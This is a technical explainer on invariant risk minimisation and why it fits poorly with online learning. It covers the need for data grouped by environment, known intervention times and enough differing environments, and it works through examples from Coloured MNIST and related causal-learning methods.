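# Why invariant risk minimisation is hard to run online: grouped data, known intervention times and batch requirements

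## What do invariant risk minimisation and online learning each ask of the data?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that the model relies only on relationships that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) for cases where a model performs well on its training data but fails once conditions change. In online learning, an older branch of machine learning, a model updates after each example in a stream. IRM could be useful here because conditions usually change over a long stream, but the two are hard to combine because IRM needs data in a form that a stream does not supply.

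### Why ordinary training picks up spurious features

Most supervised learning follows the principle of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A model $f$ turns an input $x$ into a prediction, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far the prediction lies from the true label $y$. Ideally, training would minimise the true risk, which is the expected loss over the distribution that generates the data. That distribution is unknown, so training minimises the average loss over the $n$ examples at hand:

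$$\hat R(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \cdots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Online Learning* that this step assumes the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the data the model is later used on come from the same distribution, a low average error on a large sample is good evidence that its error will stay low.

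Arjovsky and colleagues use a thought experiment about cows and camels to show what can happen otherwise. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. The formula above does not discourage this because it contains only average error, which the network can lower by using the background just as it can by using the animal's shape.

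The background is a spurious feature, meaning one whose relation to the label changes from one set of conditions to another. Suppose pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. When the pictures are pooled, the background looks like a strong predictor. Comparing the two countries shows that the strength of the link varies, and IRM relies on that comparison.

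### The IRM objective

An environment is a set of conditions for collecting data, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, written $P(X^e, Y^e)$ for environment $e$. The two countries are two environments. An intervention changes one or more of the mechanisms that generate the data, which creates a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues write these mechanisms as equations, each computing one variable from its direct causes and some noise, so an intervention replaces one or more equations. They exclude interventions that change the expected label given its direct causes, since these would leave nothing stable to learn. They allow the amount of noise in the label to vary within a finite range.

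IRM splits the model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction, so that the whole model is $w \circ \Phi$. (The word "classifier" covers the last layer of a regression model too.) The model is an invariant predictor if one and the same $w$ is optimal on top of $\Phi$ in every environment. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, this amounts to a condition on averages: whenever two environments produce the same feature value, the expected label given that value must be the same in both. The IRM problem is then

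$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } \bar w \text{ and every } e = 1, \dots, m$$

The training environments are numbered 1 to $m$, $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$, and $\bar w$ ranges over the possible replacements for the classifier $w$. The first part is close to ERM. The constraint is new, and it rules out any representation for which the best classifier differs between environments. The hope is that what holds across the training environments will also hold across a much larger set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ of unseen environments, where the aim is low worst-case risk.

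Solving this directly is difficult, because every constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a simpler objective, which they call IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} \left( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, g_e(\Phi)^2 \right), \qquad g_e(\Phi) = \left. \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi) \right|_{w=1}$$

$\Phi$ now outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier is a single number $w$, fixed at 1. Fixing $w$ is less restrictive than it might appear, because $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling of the classifier. $g_e(\Phi)$ is the gradient of the risk in environment $e$ with respect to $w$, evaluated at $w = 1$. If scaling every prediction slightly up or down would reduce the error in environment $e$, then 1 is not the optimal classifier there and the gradient is nonzero. The IRMv1 penalty is the squared gradient, and $\lambda$ sets its weight against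 the ordinary error.

### A worked example

The first example in the IRM paper has two inputs, one a cause of the target and the other an effect of it:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

$\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ denotes Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to predict $Y$ by least squares. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

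A regression on both inputs weights each by its precision. Given $X_1$, the target has variance $\sigma^2$, while $X_2$ measures the target with error variance 1. The best estimate therefore gives $X_1$ the coefficient $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. Both coefficients depend on the environment because $\sigma^2$ does.

| Inputs used | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Mean squared error in the two environments |
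|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ only | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both environments, and it is by far the least accurate of the three. ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives coefficients of 1/16 and 15/16 and an average error of 0.94, whereas the rule $\hat Y = X_1$ has an average error of 15.

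The ERM solution keeps its advantage only while $X_2$ follows $Y$. If an intervention holds $X_2$ at zero and $\sigma^2$ is 10, the ERM solution's error rises to 18.8, but the causal rule's error stays at 10. If an intervention sets $X_2$ to a million, the ERM prediction is off by more than 900,000. Since $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contains interventions of any size on $X_2$, the causal rule is the only one with a finite worst-case risk.

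The IRMv1 penalty can find this rule from the two training environments. For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the gradient in an environment with variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$2b^2 - 2\sigma^2\left[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\right]$$

At the ERM solution, the gradient is about +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, so both environments incur a penalty. The gradient is zero in both environments for only two predictors: the one that always outputs zero, and $\hat Y = X_1$. Of these, $X_1$ has the lower error. Because this causal rule is much less accurate in training than the ERM solution, it scores better on the IRMv1 objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. In the short program that Arjovsky and colleagues publish for a version of this example, $\lambda$ is effectively 100,000.

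### Coloured MNIST

Most later work on the subject uses a test with images instead of equations. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They labelled each image 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped the label at random with probability 0.25, so a model that uses only the digit cannot exceed 75% accuracy. They then coloured each digit red or green to match its final label, but used the opposite colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour alone therefore predicts the label with 80% and 90% accuracy in training, better than the digit can, but with 10% accuracy at test.

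ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. An ERM model that saw only greyscale images, and so could not use colour, scored 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM had removed most, but not all, of the model's dependence on colour.

IRM's record since then is mixed. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted artificial shortcuts in three text datasets, using three mechanisms, and reversed or removed the helpful correlation at test. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data that resembled the training set. When the shortcut was actors' names in film reviews, IRM helped little. Test accuracy rose from 73.9% under ERM to 74.5% with $\lambda = 10$, but fell to 70.4% with $\lambda =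 100$, even though the heavier penalty made the model much less sensitive to the names.

The evidence for IRM is weaker outside such controlled tests. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the four people who proposed IRM, calls the evidence that it improves on ERM "limited". *When Shift Happens* (2026) reports that ERM can rival or outperform methods designed for changing conditions, and attributes this to hidden confounding, meaning unobserved causes that inputs and labels share. A poor result for an online version of IRM could therefore come from the stream or from IRM itself.

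### Online learning

In ordinary, or batch, learning the whole training set is available before training begins. An online learner works in rounds. Hoi and colleagues describe the sequence for classification: the learner receives an input, predicts its label, sees the true label, suffers a loss and updates the model before the next input arrives. The usual yardstick is regret. If $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters in round $t$ and $\ell_t$ for the loss in that round, the regret after $T$ rounds is

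$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta_t) - \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta)$$

The second term of the regret is the loss of the best single model that could be chosen with the whole stream in view. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that online learning does not assume independent draws from one distribution. In that respect it is better suited than ERM to changing data. But regret counts only losses on the stream that arrives, whereas IRM aims to predict well in environments that may never have appeared in it. On a stream of Coloured MNIST images, a learner can keep its regret low by predicting from colour for as long as colour is reliable.

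Definitions of online learning differ in how much data the learner may store. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting, many online algorithms keep past examples in a replay buffer and sample from it at random. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) uses "streaming" only for the stricter case in which the learner processes each piece of data immediately and then discards it. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same case as training with a batch size of one, and note that randomness then does not average out within an update. Here, online learning means updating after each example without storing the whole stream, though the learner may keep a small buffer.

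### Three settings

Sequential environments are an intermediate case between the data that IRM assumes and a plain stream. Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of hospitals that contribute patient records to a shared model one after another. The learner knows which hospital the current records come from and can go over them repeatedly, but it no longer has the records from earlier hospitals. Javed, White and Bengio (2020), in *Learning Causal Models Online*, work with the plain stream, where the learner is not told when changes occur, such as a change of season, and these changes may be months apart.

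| | All environments at once | Sequential environments | Plain stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for one update | Batches from every training environment | Batches from the current environment | The latest example |
| Environment labels | Yes | Yes, one for each block | No |
| Change points | Not needed, since every example has a label | Known, at the block boundaries | Unknown |
| Repeated passes | Over all the data | Over the current block, while it lasts | No |

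Javed and colleagues call IRM "incompatible with online learning", and the table shows where the two conflict. The IRMv1 objective sums over environments, so the learner needs data grouped by environment, from environments that differ. Shuffling the examples together destroys that grouping. On a stream without labels, the natural way to group the data is by time, which requires knowing when each intervention happened. The penalty is also the square of an average over a whole environment. Arjovsky and colleagues estimate it from two separate random batches per environment, for every training environment at each update, while an online learner has only one example per update, from the current environment.

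## Why must the data be sorted by environment, and how many environments are needed?

IRMv1 penalises a predictor when rescaling its output would reduce the error in some environment. A predictor that relies on a spurious feature tends to be overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another, and pooling the data makes these errors cancel.

### What pooling removes

A simplified version of Coloured MNIST shows the cancellation in numbers. Colour agrees with the label with probability $p = 0.8$ in the first training environment and $p = 0.9$ in the second. Assume that both environments supply the same amount of data and that the two labels are equally common. A predictor that uses only colour outputs a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds that the label is 1. The logit is $a$ for the colour that usually goes with label 1 and $-a$ for the other colour. The function $\text{sigmoid}(a)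 = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ converts a logit into a probability, so $\text{sigmoid}(a)$ is the predictor's confidence that colour and label agree. If the classifier multiplies the logit by $w$, the expected cross-entropy in an environment is

$$R^e(w) = p \ln\left(1+e^{-wa}\right) + (1-p)\ln\left(1+e^{wa}\right)$$

and its derivative at $w = 1$ is

$$g_e = a\,(\text{sigmoid}(a) - p)$$

When $a$ is nonzero, the gradient is zero only if the predictor's confidence equals the true rate of agreement. No single value of $a$ can make that confidence equal both 0.8 and 0.9.

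In the pooled data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, so the best colour-only predictor has $\text{sigmoid}(a) = 0.85$, which gives $a \approx 1.73$. The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, so the best digit-only predictor has a logit of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ in each.

| Predictor | Gradient, $p = 0.8$ | Gradient, $p = 0.9$ | Penalty in each environment | Penalty on pooled data | Average loss |
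|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | +0.087 | −0.087 | 0.0075 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Digit only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

IRMv1 squares each environment's gradient before adding them, so the colour predictor's gradients of +0.087 and −0.087 both add to the penalty. Pooling the data averages the gradients first, which gives zero.

With the environments kept apart, the digit-only predictor scores better on the IRMv1 objective than every colour-only predictor once $\lambda$ exceeds about 20. On the pooled data, the best colour-only predictor has a lower loss than the digit-only one and no penalty, so it scores better at any value of $\lambda$. Pooling has the same effect on predictors that combine features. Minimising the average error on a single group of data also finds the best scale for the output, so the ERM solution has zero gradient with respect to that scale and incurs no penalty. With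 only one group, IRMv1 therefore has the same solution as ERM.

The pooled data has the same distribution as data from a single environment in which colour and label agree 85% of the time, so a learner cannot in general recover the environments from it without further information or assumptions.

Many datasets are already mixed when researchers receive them. Arjovsky and colleagues write that shuffling "is something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and give MNIST as an example. The original NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets more alike but discarded the information about what is stable from one writer to another.

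A stream has an advantage over a shuffled dataset because its examples arrive in the order they were produced. Examples from the same environment therefore tend to be close together. A learner that samples at random from a large replay buffer loses that order unless it also stores each example's time or environment.

### Which groupings keep the invariance

Sorting the data helps only if some useful relationship stays the same across the groups. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore count an intervention as valid only if it preserves the label's expected value given its direct causes and creates no causal loop. In Coloured MNIST, a valid intervention can change how often colour matches the label, but not how often the label is wrong.

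Suppose colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while the digit agrees 75% of the time in the first and 65% in the second because the annotators there made more mistakes. The best digit-only predictor on the pooled data has a penalty of about 0.0018 in each environment, and the best colour-only predictor has none, so IRM would keep colour and discard the digit. IRM allows the variance of the label noise to differ between environments, but flipping a binary label more often also changes its expected value, which makes the intervention invalid. A learner on a stream has to take whatever interventions occur, including invalid ones such as this one.

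Hidden causes complicate the matter. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three situations in which an unobserved cause affects both the label and a misleading feature:

- The link between the hidden cause and the feature varies. This is a valid intervention, and it is the one they tested.
- The link between the hidden cause and the label varies. No stable relationship remains, and IRM fails systematically.
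- Both links stay fixed, but the hidden cause becomes more or less common. This counts as valid under the formal definition, yet the best prediction from the observed features can still change.

The best predictor can also change between environments when the label produces the features and the classes change in frequency. Suppose a disease causes a symptom in 75% of the patients who have it, and 25% of other patients have the symptom too. If half of all patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 75% chance of having it. If one patient in five has the disease, the chance is 43%. The disease causes the symptom at the same rate in both cases, but no single predictor based on the symptom is optimal in both. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem in their film-genre task by keeping the classes balanced in training and at test. The classes don't stay balanced in a stream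 of patient records that runs through a flu season.

A poor choice of sorting variable can do the same damage without any intervention. Random subsets do not work as environments because they share one distribution. Splitting on an arbitrary variable creates differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also destroy the invariance. If someone sorts the Coloured MNIST images by whether the digit matches the label, the digit predicts the label perfectly in one group and is always wrong in the other, while colour is equally reliable in both. IRM would again keep colour. Time is usually a safer variable, since the image and its label rarely affect when the example arrives. However, sorting by time does not protect the invariance if the labelling process changes between two periods.

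### How many environments the theory requires

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent combinations of inputs that it keeps. A predictor that is invariant across the training environments is then invariant across all environments, provided that the number of training environments exceeds

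$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

and that the environments differ in sufficiently independent ways. Roughly, each such environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint. With 100 inputs and a rank of 10, the expression equals 100, so the theorem requires 101 environments. A rank of 50 lowers the requirement to 53, and a rank of 1 raises it to 200.

This condition is pessimistic. It requires four environments for the earlier regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$, although two were enough to identify the causal rule. In another experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues used ten causal inputs and ten effects of the target. Under the theorem, a representation that keeps the ten causes would need 13 environments. With only three, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in every setting they tried, usually by orders of magnitude. They report that two environments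 are often enough in practice, but they could not prove a corresponding result for non-linear models.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives the exact minimum number of environments for a linear classification problem in which all features are Gaussian given the label. The invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, while the mean and variance of the spurious features differ between environments. Even with unlimited data from every environment, the solution to the IRM problem ignores the spurious features only if there are more environments than spurious features. With 5 invariant and 50 spurious features, the minimum is 51 environments, whereas the condition of Arjovsky and colleagues would require 62.

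The threshold exists because several unstable features can combine into a stable one. Suppose that each coloured digit also has a border, whose shade agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, while colour agrees 80% and 90% of the time. Given the label, border and colour vary independently. Neither feature is invariant by itself, but a count of how many of them indicate label 1 is invariant. When both do, the label is 1 with probability 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or 97%, in either environment. When they disagree, the probability is 50%. A predictor that uses this count is 85% accurate in training, against 75% for one that uses the digit's shape, so IRM would select the count. A third environment can rule it out. If colour and border agree with the label 70% and 80% of the time there, the 97% probability falls to 90%, and the count no longer satisfies the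 constraint.

For non-linear models, adding environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. Nearly all the training data lie in the region where it uses the invariant features, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different test environment, nearly all the data lie outside that region, and if the spurious correlations are reversed there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time. This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap. The environments in Coloured MNIST do overlap, because every combination of digit and colour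 occurs in each one.

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure that occurs even when the environments overlap completely. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, and proved that any two distinct environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors. IRMv1 can still select a predictor that is not invariant, because its penalty measures only whether rescaling the whole output would reduce the loss. A predictor can pass that test even when its individual predictions are wrong in every environment.

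In Kamath and colleagues' example, the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees with it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test. The test loss was 0.18 for the invariant predictor, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the predictor that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows. Adding any number of environments in which colour agrees more than 72% of the time does not change this outcome. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, so their losses differ only because their confidence differs. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on an image version of this problem, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM, but not worse.

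They also found that exact invariance is fragile. In an example with three environments, requiring every gradient to be exactly zero gave the right predictor. After they shifted the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, the same requirement gave a predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such errors better because it does not force the gradients to exactly zero.

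*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples ERM and IRM need. If the mix of inputs changes but the relation between the full input and the label does not, both methods reach the same predictor with similar amounts of data. If the inputs include an effect of the label, as in Coloured MNIST, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM remains biased however much data it has. In these cases, IRM can get within a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal predictor using a number of examples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many examples.

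This guarantee also depends on the number of environments. For polynomial models of degree $p$ with $n$ inputs, the number required grows as $n^p$, so a degree-3 model with ten inputs needs on the order of 1,000 environments. The analysis also assumes that examples are drawn independently and labelled by environment, but a plain stream provides neither independence nor labels.

Ahuja and colleagues tested their predictions on four versions of Coloured MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. IRM and ERM performed similarly on the version where only the mix of inputs changed, and IRM did better on the other three. On the version with a hidden common cause, IRM's error was still 45%, only slightly better than guessing, while ERM's was 70%.

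### Environments that differ too little

The environments must also differ enough. In the colour example, let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two agreement rates, with their average still at 0.85. The penalty on the pooled colour-only predictor is about $0.75\,\Delta^2$ in each environment, so shrinking the gap from 0.10 to 0.02 divides the penalty by 25. At the smaller gap, the digit-only predictor beats every colour-only predictor only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 465, whereas $\lambda = 20$ was enough at a gap of 0.10.

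Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, give a related reason for IRMv1's failures. They prove that the penalty in any training environment is at most a constant times the total training error. If the environments are so similar that a spurious feature yields a low error in all of them, the penalty must also be low. Large networks are especially prone to this problem because they can reach a very low training error.

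An experiment tested the effect with five causal inputs and five spurious ones, in two environments that differed only in the scale of the noise. The table shows the average squared distance of IRMv1's weights from their ideal values, which are 1 for the causal inputs and 0 for the spurious ones.

| Noise scales in the two environments | Error on causal weights | Error on spurious weights |
|---|---|---|
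| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 |

In the last row, IRMv1 did worse than a model that ignored the causal inputs altogether, which would have a causal error of 1. Yoshida and Slavakis modify the penalty to give extra weight to the environment with the largest violation. This cut the causal error from 0.80 to 0.22 in the middle row, but only from 1.42 to 1.01 in the last. A better penalty can therefore compensate for some lack of diversity, but not for environments that are nearly identical.

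Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, put the trade-off into a formula. Their separation parameter $\gamma$ measures how far the average values of the spurious features differ between environments once the invariant features are known. In a linear model with $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant, the number of examples needed from each of $m$ environments is proportional to

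$$\frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2}$$

Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, while doubling the separation $\gamma$ divides them by four. By this formula, 20 environments with $\gamma = 0.6$ need only a ninth as many examples each as 80 environments with $\gamma = 0.1$. If the environments do not differ, no amount of data is enough. The formula holds only if the environments vary in every spurious direction, which takes at least $d - k + 1$ environments.

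Their experiments mostly support this. In simulations, the method correctly selected 20% of the invariant features when $\gamma$ was 0.1 and 100% when it was 0.6. On a version of Coloured MNIST, IRM's accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 61% with identical training environments to 84% with very different ones, while ERM's rose from 54% to 76%. IRM led by seven points even when the environments were identical, so part of its benefit in this test must come from something other than differences between them.

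Zhou and colleagues also identify a limit on computation. They construct problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search can find the invariant feature from a moderate number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can. The proof assumes that a certain search problem, in which a few relevant variables are hidden among many, is hard on average. The result concerns the worst case, and the paper describes several kinds of structure that make the task tractable. If the assumption holds, the limit applies even to a learner that has all the data, sorted by environment, from the start, so it also applies to an online learner that makes one quick update per example.

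### How long a stream would take

Zhou and colleagues and the other theorists assume the environments are already available, but in a stream they arrive over time. Suppose the stream changes with the seasons, as in the example from Javed and colleagues, and every season is a new environment. The table shows how long it would take to collect the required number of environments.

| Condition | Example | Environments | Time at four a year |
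|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit colour problem (Kamath and colleagues) | One digit bit, one colour bit | 2 | 6 months |
| More environments than spurious features (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | 10 spurious features | 11 | 2 years 9 months |
| At least $d-k+1$ (Zhou and colleagues) | 20 dimensions, 4 of them invariant | 17 | 4 years 3 months |
| More than $d-r+d/r$ (Arjovsky and colleagues) | 100 inputs, rank 10 | 101 | 25 years 3 months |
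| Of the order of $n^p$ (Ahuja and colleagues) | 10 inputs, degree 3 | About 1,000 | About 250 years |

Only the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues is known to be both necessary and sufficient, and only within their model. The longer times in the table are therefore how long a learner would need to be guaranteed success, though it might succeed sooner.

The table is optimistic in one respect, because the second winter will probably resemble the first. If the seasons repeated exactly, the stream would never supply more than four distinct environments, which under Rosenfeld's threshold is enough for at most three spurious features. More frequent changes would shorten the wait but leave fewer examples from each environment. The learner must also retain some information about old environments to compare them with new ones, and the first season ends more than two years before the eleventh begins.

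### Environments built by hand

Researchers who test IRM usually construct the environments themselves. Grunenwald and colleagues built two for each of their nine main tests. In the tests where the label generates the shortcut, they inserted a marker word throughout each text, such as "pine" or "ash" in descriptions of film plots. The word matched the label 70% of the time in the first environment, 90% in the second and never in the test data. Test accuracy rose from 14.7% under ERM to 72.8% under IRM for film plots, from 11.7% to 67.2% for book reviews and from 41.7% to 79.8% for news articles. The smallest gain in the nine tests, from 62.2% to 69.1%, was for a shortcut based on a hidden common cause.

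They also varied the gap between the environments. For two of the three mechanisms, they kept the average strength of the shortcut at 0.85, the same as in the colour example. With no gap, IRM did no better than ERM. IRM often started to discard the shortcut with only a small gap, and its test accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

Another of their experiments used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in a collection of 397,000 online biographies, but the environments were still artificial. For each pair of professions, Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the correlation in the test data. Across ten pairs, IRM raised the average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for similar professions, where a classifier is more likely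 to rely on gender, though for attorneys and paralegals IRM still reached only 47.1%. Building these environments required a gender label for every biography, so the researchers had to know the spurious feature in advance.

The choice of $\lambda$ also used information an online learner would not have. Grunenwald and colleagues set it to 100 for their main tests because that value gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on the reversed data in 31 of 48 configurations. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original Coloured MNIST experiment also used results from the test environment to select IRM's settings.

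IRM has done less well with environments that researchers did not build themselves. Grunenwald and colleagues cite WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, on which IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. They also cite work by Dranker and colleagues on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, IRM helped little when the environments were existing text genres, and more when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

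## Why does it matter when each intervention happened?

Grouping a stream by time means splitting it at its change points, the moments when its distribution changes. The examples don't show where those points are, so a learner must either be given them or estimate them.

### The cost of a misplaced boundary

Suppose colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, the environment switches every 1,000 examples, and the learner detects each switch 250 examples late. Each of its groups then contains 750 examples from one environment and 250 from the other. Colour agrees with the label 82.5% of the time in half of the groups and 87.5% in the rest, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5. The penalty depends on the square of the gap, so it falls to a quarter of its value.

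| Share of each group from the wrong environment | Agreement rates | Gap | Penalty on the colour-only predictor | $\lambda$ at which the digit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% and 90% | 0.10 | 0.0075 | About 20 |
| 10% | 81% and 89% | 0.08 | 0.0048 | About 30 |
| 25% | 82.5% and 87.5% | 0.05 | 0.0019 | About 75 |
| 50% | 85% and 85% | 0 | 0 | Never |

If a share $q$ of each group comes from the other environment, the penalty is multiplied by $(1-2q)^2$. The reduction therefore depends on the delay relative to the length of an environment. Javed and colleagues built an online version of Coloured MNIST in which the agreement rate has a 0.01% chance of changing at each step, so an environment lasts 10,000 examples on average. A delay of 250 examples would reduce the penalty by only about a tenth there, but would remove it entirely if each environment lasted 500 examples.

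Some delay in detecting a change is unavoidable because the learner can only estimate the agreement rate. If it compares $n$ examples from before a possible change with $n$ from after it, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A gap of 0.10 reaches three standard errors at about 225 examples on each side, and a gap of 0.05 at about 900. Once the learner notices the change, it can move the boundary back only if it has stored the recent examples.

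An unnecessary boundary does less harm than a missing one. Splitting one environment in two leaves fewer examples in each group, but it doesn't mix data from different environments.

### Methods that compare before and after

Other causal learning methods also depend on timing. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) use how fast a model adapts after an intervention to infer which of two variables causes the other.

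The disease example from the previous section shows why adaptation speed is informative. When the disease became rarer, the chance of the symptom given the disease stayed the same, but the chance of the disease given the symptom fell. A model that stores the frequency of the disease and the chance of the symptom with and without it has to relearn only one number, the disease's frequency. A model that instead stores the frequency of the symptom and the chance of the disease with and without it has to relearn all three. If each variable has $N$ possible values and only the cause changes, the correct model has to relearn $N-1$ parameters and the reversed one $N^2-1$. When $N = 10$, the correct model relearns 9 parameters and the reversed one relearns 99.

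Bengio and colleagues train both models on plenty of data from before the intervention, where the two fit equally well. They then update each model on a short run of examples from after it and add up the log-likelihoods of those examples along the way. Let $\Delta$ be the total for "A causes B" minus the total for "B causes A". The learner's belief that A causes B is $\text{sigmoid}(\gamma)$, and the gradient of its loss with respect to $\gamma$ is

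$$\text{sigmoid}(\gamma) - \text{sigmoid}(\gamma + \Delta)$$

If the belief that A causes B starts at 50% and $\Delta = 2$, the gradient is $0.50 - 0.88 = -0.38$, so gradient descent strengthens that belief.

The learner needs the time of each intervention, but not a description of it. In experiments with $N = 10$, the two models differed most in the first 10 to 20 examples after the change, and eventually they fitted the new data equally well. A learner that detected the change 250 examples late would miss the most informative examples. The method also needs many changes. The belief went from 50% to near certainty within 500 episodes of adaptation, which would take 125 years if each episode required a new season. A version with neural networks needed 50 to 100 episodes.

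*Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) drops the adaptation step and directly measures how much the probability of B given A, and of A given B, changes between the two datasets. The method therefore doesn't depend on the first few examples, but it still needs data from before and after the intervention.

Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, extend the approach to larger sets of variables and to interventions whose target is unknown. Their method keeps a probability for every possible causal link and repeats three phases:

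1. It draws possible causal graphs from these probabilities and fits neural networks to data collected without any intervention.
2. An intervention changes one variable. The method guesses that the target is the variable whose values the networks now predict much worse than before. It then scores a new set of graphs by how well they predict the other variables.
3. The intervention ends, and the method raises the probabilities of links that appeared in high-scoring graphs.

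"Unknown" here refers to the intervention's target, not its timing. The second phase starts and ends with the intervention, and the method then returns to undisturbed data. Ke and colleagues could arrange this because their simulator could supply samples with or without an intervention on request.

Javed and colleagues object that such data is rarely available from a stream. Data from before and after an intervention may be days or months apart, as with the seasons, and a practical online learner cannot sample from both at once. They add that many interventions go unobserved because other agents or outside factors, such as the weather, cause them.

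The objection about distance in time applies more strongly to Ke and colleagues' method, which repeatedly returns to undisturbed data, than to Bengio and colleagues' method. Bengio and colleagues' models already summarise the data from before the change, so after an abrupt change the learner needs only the next few examples. A slow change, such as the arrival of winter, does not happen at a single moment. Unobserved interventions are a problem for both methods because neither can begin its comparison without a signal that something has changed.

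Javed and colleagues make an exception for an agent whose own actions cause the intervention. A robot that switches on a lamp knows when the light changed and can collect examples from before and after the change within seconds. It can also switch the lamp off again, restoring the normal conditions that Ke and colleagues' method requires. In this case, before-and-after methods can run online. But the agent learns only about the things it can change, so a robot can't use this approach to find out which of its predictions depend on the season.

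### Detecting changes or tracking them

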